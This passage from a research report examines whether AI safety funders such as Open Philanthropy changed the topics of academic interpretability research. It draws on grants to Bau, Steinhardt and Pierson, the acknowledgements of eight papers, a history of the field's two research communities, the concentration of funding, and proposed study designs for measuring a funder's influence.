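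This is strong evidence of selection, but it doesn't show what the grantees would have done without the money. A professor with ten years of interpretability papers could still have moved to a better-funded subject.

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Open Philanthropy supported through grants to Bau, Belinkov and Sam Marks, addresses both old and new questions. One experiment finds the circuit a language model uses to make a verb agree with its subject, a problem Belinkov had co-written a paper on in 2021. Another corrects a classifier that was meant to identify people's jobs from their biographies but relied on their gender. The researchers found the features the classifier was using and removed those that a person judged irrelevant to the task.

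The paper's acknowledgments list several people who discussed the ideas behind this second experiment, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the AI control nonprofit. So safety researchers probably did influence part of the paper, but through conversation. Marks and Bau might have had the same discussions without a grant, although the grant paid for Marks to be at Northeastern.

### More money for the same work

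Bau's later grants fit the capacity explanation. Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its annual support between 2022 and 2024 but described the purpose in the same words for each grant.

Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, is an even clearer case. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for the laboratory to buy computing, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). That is about $863,000 a year, enough to rent between 28 and 49 H100s continuously at the specialist cloud firms' September 2026 prices. Open Philanthropy had already supported the laboratory in March 2022, and by 2024 Steinhardt had co-written a paper interpreting the image model CLIP.

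The grant covers any research related to AI safety, so interpretability will get only part of the computing. Steinhardt's group can choose its own questions within AI safety. Extra processors may still change which questions it chooses, even without pressure from the funder, because a group with 30 GPUs can study models that are too large to load on four.

### Emma Pierson's grant

The clearest candidate for topic steering is a grant to Emma Pierson, also at Berkeley. *Emma Pierson*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of its former fellow, describes her as a computer scientist who develops methods for studying inequality and healthcare. In February 2025 her group released *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, which introduced a method for finding what in a collection of texts predicts a given outcome.

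To analyze restaurant reviews, for example, a language model first converts each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the embeddings, then select the features that best predict how many stars the reviewer gave. Another language model reads reviews in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common, such as complaints about food poisoning. Finally, the researchers check whether the description predicts the ratings of reviews they had set aside.

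In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $499,597 over three years for Pierson to expand on this work. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025) describes the new purpose as finding properties of prompts that cause AI models to produce harmful responses. The steps are nearly the same, with prompts in place of the reviews and a record of whether the model's response was harmful in place of the star rating. Pierson can also use the money to try newer kinds of SAE and related networks.

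Analysing about 114,000 congressional speeches with the original method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, so most of the grant presumably pays for people. The grant comes to about $167,000 a year, enough for three PhD students at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's minimum rates, before overhead.

There is a straightforward case that safety funding influenced the choice of topic. A researcher known for work on health and inequality had a method for analysing ordinary text, such as restaurant reviews, and a safety funder paid to apply it to harmful AI behaviour, a topic much closer to the funder's interests.

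But Pierson's group was already turning to AI data. In July 2025 it presented *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* at a major machine learning conference. The paper applied the method to six datasets that developers use to train language models, each recording which of two answers people preferred. The group could hardly have done this work in the few weeks between the grant and the conference. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* also lists Pierson as affiliated with a safety research center, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

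Open Philanthropy could still have influenced the project before making the award. Its call was open from early 2025, and Pierson may have discussed the project with its staff months earlier than the award. The grant entry does not mention the call. A funder can change what researchers work on as soon as they start writing an application, so comparing papers from before and after an award date can miss that influence.

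The full version of the preferences study appeared in 2026 and acknowledges funding from eight sources, including Open Philanthropy. In one popular dataset, people tended to prefer answers that complied with toxic requests over answers that refused. The group reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples and retrained a reward model, which scores answers during a language model's training. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. This is useful safety research, but it addresses flaws in training data rather than the grant's question about harmful prompts. The grant runs until 2028, so the group may still study that question.

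Other researchers made a similar shift at about the same time. In August 2025, a team supervised by Neel Nanda and Lewis Smith published *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, which used SAEs to compare text from different models. It found that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more often than other leading models did. The team expanded the work in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). This suggests that the idea did not depend on Pierson's grant. It is weaker evidence that the idea did not depend on safety funding in general, because Nanda has worked in the safety field for years.

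Outside that field, the method stayed closer to its original use. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes several groups using SAEs to generate hypotheses for social science. Safety funders paid for the other use of SAEs, studying AI behaviour.

The grant probably influenced which question about AI Pierson's group took up, and gave the group time to pursue it. It probably did not prompt the group to start working with AI data. Pierson still does health research, so the grant seems to have added a subject without replacing one.

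This project is also a borderline example of interpretability, because its SAE takes embeddings of a text as input, not the activations of the model that responds to it. This makes it a black-box method for the model under study, which is why Nanda's team could use a similar one on Grok 4. The best evidence that a safety funder changed the direction of an SAE project therefore comes from work that doesn't require access to the model's internals.

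### Who the papers thank

A paper's acknowledgements show who supported its authors. The table covers eight papers from 2024 to 2026, sorted by type of funder. Two come largely from Bau's laboratory and two from Pierson's group. All eight were chosen because they are relevant to the funders discussed in this report. The sample is small and not random, so its percentages can't be reliably applied to the whole field.

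| Paper | Year | Safety funders | Government | Companies | Universities and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues on NNsight | 2024 | Open Philanthropy, Manifund regrant | NSF | – | Zuckerman fellowship |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | 2024 | Open Philanthropy, Manifund regrant | NSF, Israel Science Foundation | – | Azrieli and Zuckerman fellowships |
| The Harvard chatbot dashboard | 2024 | Open Philanthropy | – | OpenAI | Harvard fellowship, two other charitable funders |
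| *InterpBench* | 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund, AI Safety Support, FAR AI (computing) | – | – | – |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* | 2025 | – | – | OpenAI (credits) | – |
| *eDIF* | 2025 | – | – | – | No outside grant |
| *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, full version | 2026 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund | NSF | Google, LinkedIn | Schmidt Sciences fellowship, two other awards |
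| *Parasite Features* (2026) | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | NSF | – | Harrington fellowship |

Six of the eight papers acknowledge a safety funder, and all of those except *InterpBench* also acknowledge another source of money. All four papers with NSF support also have safety money. One would expect this overlap if both kinds of funder were choosing the same strong laboratories, which again points to selection.

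Much of this money supports individual researchers rather than specific papers. For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the NSF funded a graduate fellowship for one author, Eric Michaud, while Open Philanthropy, Manifund and the Zuckerman programme each supported other authors. None of these funders necessarily chose the experiment. An acknowledgement of Open Philanthropy is therefore weak evidence that it steered the topic, just as an acknowledgement of the NSF is weak evidence that the government wanted research on SAE circuits.

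Public and general science funders have supported some closely related research. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* describes a way to steer open-weight language models through their internal representations. The researchers found that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and they expect the approach to lead to safety improvements. NSF, the Simons Foundation and an NSF-funded institute at the university helped pay for the research. NSF has also given Ziyu Yao an early-career award for mechanistic interpretability. Academics were willing to study these subjects for ordinary scientific reasons, which makes it harder to credit safety funders with creating the interest.

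*Parasite Features* also suggests that safety money can support more than applied safety research. It examines spurious pathways in causal abstraction, the attempt to match a network's computation to a simpler causal model. Kyle Mahowald, a linguist and co-author, has support from Coefficient Giving and NSF. The paper tests whether an interpretability method can be trusted, which matters to a safety funder, but linguists and computer scientists would have good reason to study this even without a safety motive.

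### A divided research community

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", contains the best-known criticism of how money and status have affected the field. It describes two communities that studied the same language models. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language. Its members were analysing neural networks by 2016 and held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018.

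The other community formed around Chris Olah's work. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit research from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. The two methods were clearly different in computer vision. But when Olah's followers moved on to language models, researchers in that field were already using probes, studying single neurons and testing their findings by intervening on a model. Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums that NLP researchers did not read.

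Once mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old results. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one prominent paper for ignoring about five years of directly relevant research. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, has conceded that researchers in his field made little effort to publish in specialist NLP venues.

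Saphra and Wiegreffe think money helped spread the newer label "mechanistic interpretability." They point out that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars to the field, and that students were excited about it. NLP researchers therefore had good reasons to use the term for their own work. By 2024 it could mean research on causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, any work by the newer community, or interpretability in general.

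Counting papers or grant titles by keyword can make a new label look like a new topic. Suppose a professor called a 2019 paper "probing" and calls a similar 2025 paper "mechanistic interpretability". The count would show a new mechanistic project, though only the label has changed. Measuring whether funders steered research topics therefore requires comparing the experiments themselves.

Open Philanthropy funded researchers from the older community more often than this history might suggest, so the newcomers did not simply take money from that community. Its first round of grants included Belinkov. It also funded Potts and Mahowald, who both study language, and Potts co-wrote a 2024 benchmark that tests interpretability methods on linguistic tasks.

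Safety funders probably had more influence on people who had not yet chosen a field. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the MATS mentoring programme a key route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave it $3,382,029 for two rounds of training (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). If a mathematician joins MATS and then starts a PhD on circuits, a study of professors' publications would not show that change of subject. Anthropic's results, or the chance to contribute to a young field, may also have attracted such a student.

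### Neglected topics

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that linguistics and automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines, were growing but still niche subjects in mechanistic interpretability. Circuits and SAEs received far more attention. After Anthropic published promising SAE results in 2023, many similar papers followed. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on SAEs and related methods.

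Funders are hard to blame for this concentration, because Anthropic's papers started it and Open Philanthropy specifically asked for alternatives to SAEs in its 2025 call. Its list leaned towards areas its staff knew, but it was open to proposals on other topics.

Safety funders have also paid for a good deal of criticism of SAEs. Nora Belrose, whose work at EleutherAI received Open Philanthropy's largest disclosed interpretability grant, co-wrote a paper showing that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, and another showing that transcoders, a rival method, are better for interpretability. MATS lists among its fellows' work a paper on the shortcomings of current SAEs and the need for comparisons with strong, simple baselines. If researchers were afraid to upset their funders, there would probably be fewer papers like these. But all three concern a method that safety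 researchers already cared about, so they provide little evidence about research on other subjects.

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 pilot excluded scientific uses of interpretability unless the project tested what they contributed to work on deception, even though a review it commissioned from Sharkey and colleagues included extracting scientific knowledge from AI models among the field's main goals. A biologist who wants to learn from a protein model would have to seek funding elsewhere, perhaps from NSF. This specialisation becomes a problem for the field only if general science funders withdraw at the same time, which NSF's recent cuts make more likely.

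### Dependence on a few funders

Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that safety researchers might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability, whose value some already doubted, and that "some generous resources could disappear". They expected many researchers to continue anyway, out of scientific curiosity.

The table shows that safety funding is concentrated. Five of the six papers with safety money acknowledge Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, which are the same organisation. The sixth, *InterpBench*, had help from the Long-Term Future Fund and FAR AI, both of which have received money from Open Philanthropy. If Coefficient Giving rejects a researcher's application, several of the alternatives may depend partly on the same donor.

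Joint funds bring in more donors, but many of the same donors back more than one fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund as a fund of more than $10 million that began in late 2023. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. Of these five, all but Google also contribute to Britain's Alignment Project. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced its own closure.

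When funding is concentrated, laboratories are vulnerable if the main funder changes its mind or runs short of staff. By one count, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, excluding those for evaluations, were on course to fall by more than 80% between 2022 and 2024, partly because it had too few grantmakers. A laboratory that hired PhD students in 2022 expecting continued support could have run short of money before they graduated.

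This worry has some good answers. Open Philanthropy supported basic interpretability when few others did, and a professor is better off with one generous funder than with none. It also renewed its support for Bau's group during the decline, which its grantmakers blamed on a lack of excellent proposals as well as a lack of staff. Its spending rose again in 2025. Funders also decide separately, even when they share donors. NSF's reviewers chose the projects in the safety programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund, and OpenAI promised not to influence the Alignment Project's choices.

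The most direct testimony that funders steered research topics still comes from Jake Mendel and a colleague at Coefficient Giving, who described reshaping applicants' plans and drawing new people into AI safety. They had seen the applications, but they would regard these changes as success and had a recruiter's incentive to emphasise their influence. Neither said how many of the projects concerned interpretability.

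### What would count as proof

The best available test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with researchers who narrowly missed one. A funder that scores proposals could identify both groups from the scores closest to its cut-off, where proposals differ little in quality and luck plays a large part. An independent team would read both groups' papers from the three years before the decision and the three years after it, without knowing who had won.

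Suppose 10% of the papers in both groups concerned deception or harmful behaviour before the decision. Afterwards the share is 40% among the winners and 25% among those who narrowly missed. The winners' share rose by 30 percentage points, but the others' share rose by 15 points without the grant. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference:

(40% − 10%) − (25% − 10%) = 15 percentage points

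A result like this would be evidence of topic steering. If the winners published twice as many papers but on the same subjects as before, that would be evidence that the grants added capacity. If the two groups were similar in both the number of papers and their subjects, the funder had mainly selected people who would have done the work anyway.

The comparison would have two weaknesses. Unsuccessful applicants might get money from Schmidt Sciences or NSF for the same project, which would make the first grant look less important than it was. The sample would also be small. Open Philanthropy's April 2022 round named only six interpretability researchers, so one unusual laboratory could change the result. A study would probably have to combine several rounds and funders.

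Comparing funded applicants with those who narrowly lost would also miss the influence of the call for proposals. A professor who designs a lie detector for a Schmidt Sciences application and narrowly loses may build it anyway. Both groups would have changed topic, so the comparison would show no effect. To detect this influence, researchers would need a third group of similar academics who never applied.

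Open Philanthropy may already have some useful evidence. Applicants to its 2025 call first sent a 300-word description of their idea, and some wrote a full proposal after hearing from staff. Comparing the two documents would show how much the projects changed. Applicants' unsuccessful NSF proposals would also help, because they show what the same people wanted to do when writing for a different funder, but the applicants would have to share these themselves.

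In future rounds, a funder could draw lots among proposals that its reviewers rate equally. Any lasting difference between funded and unfunded applicants would then be much easier to attribute to the grant. The funder would give up very little, since it already considers these projects equally good.
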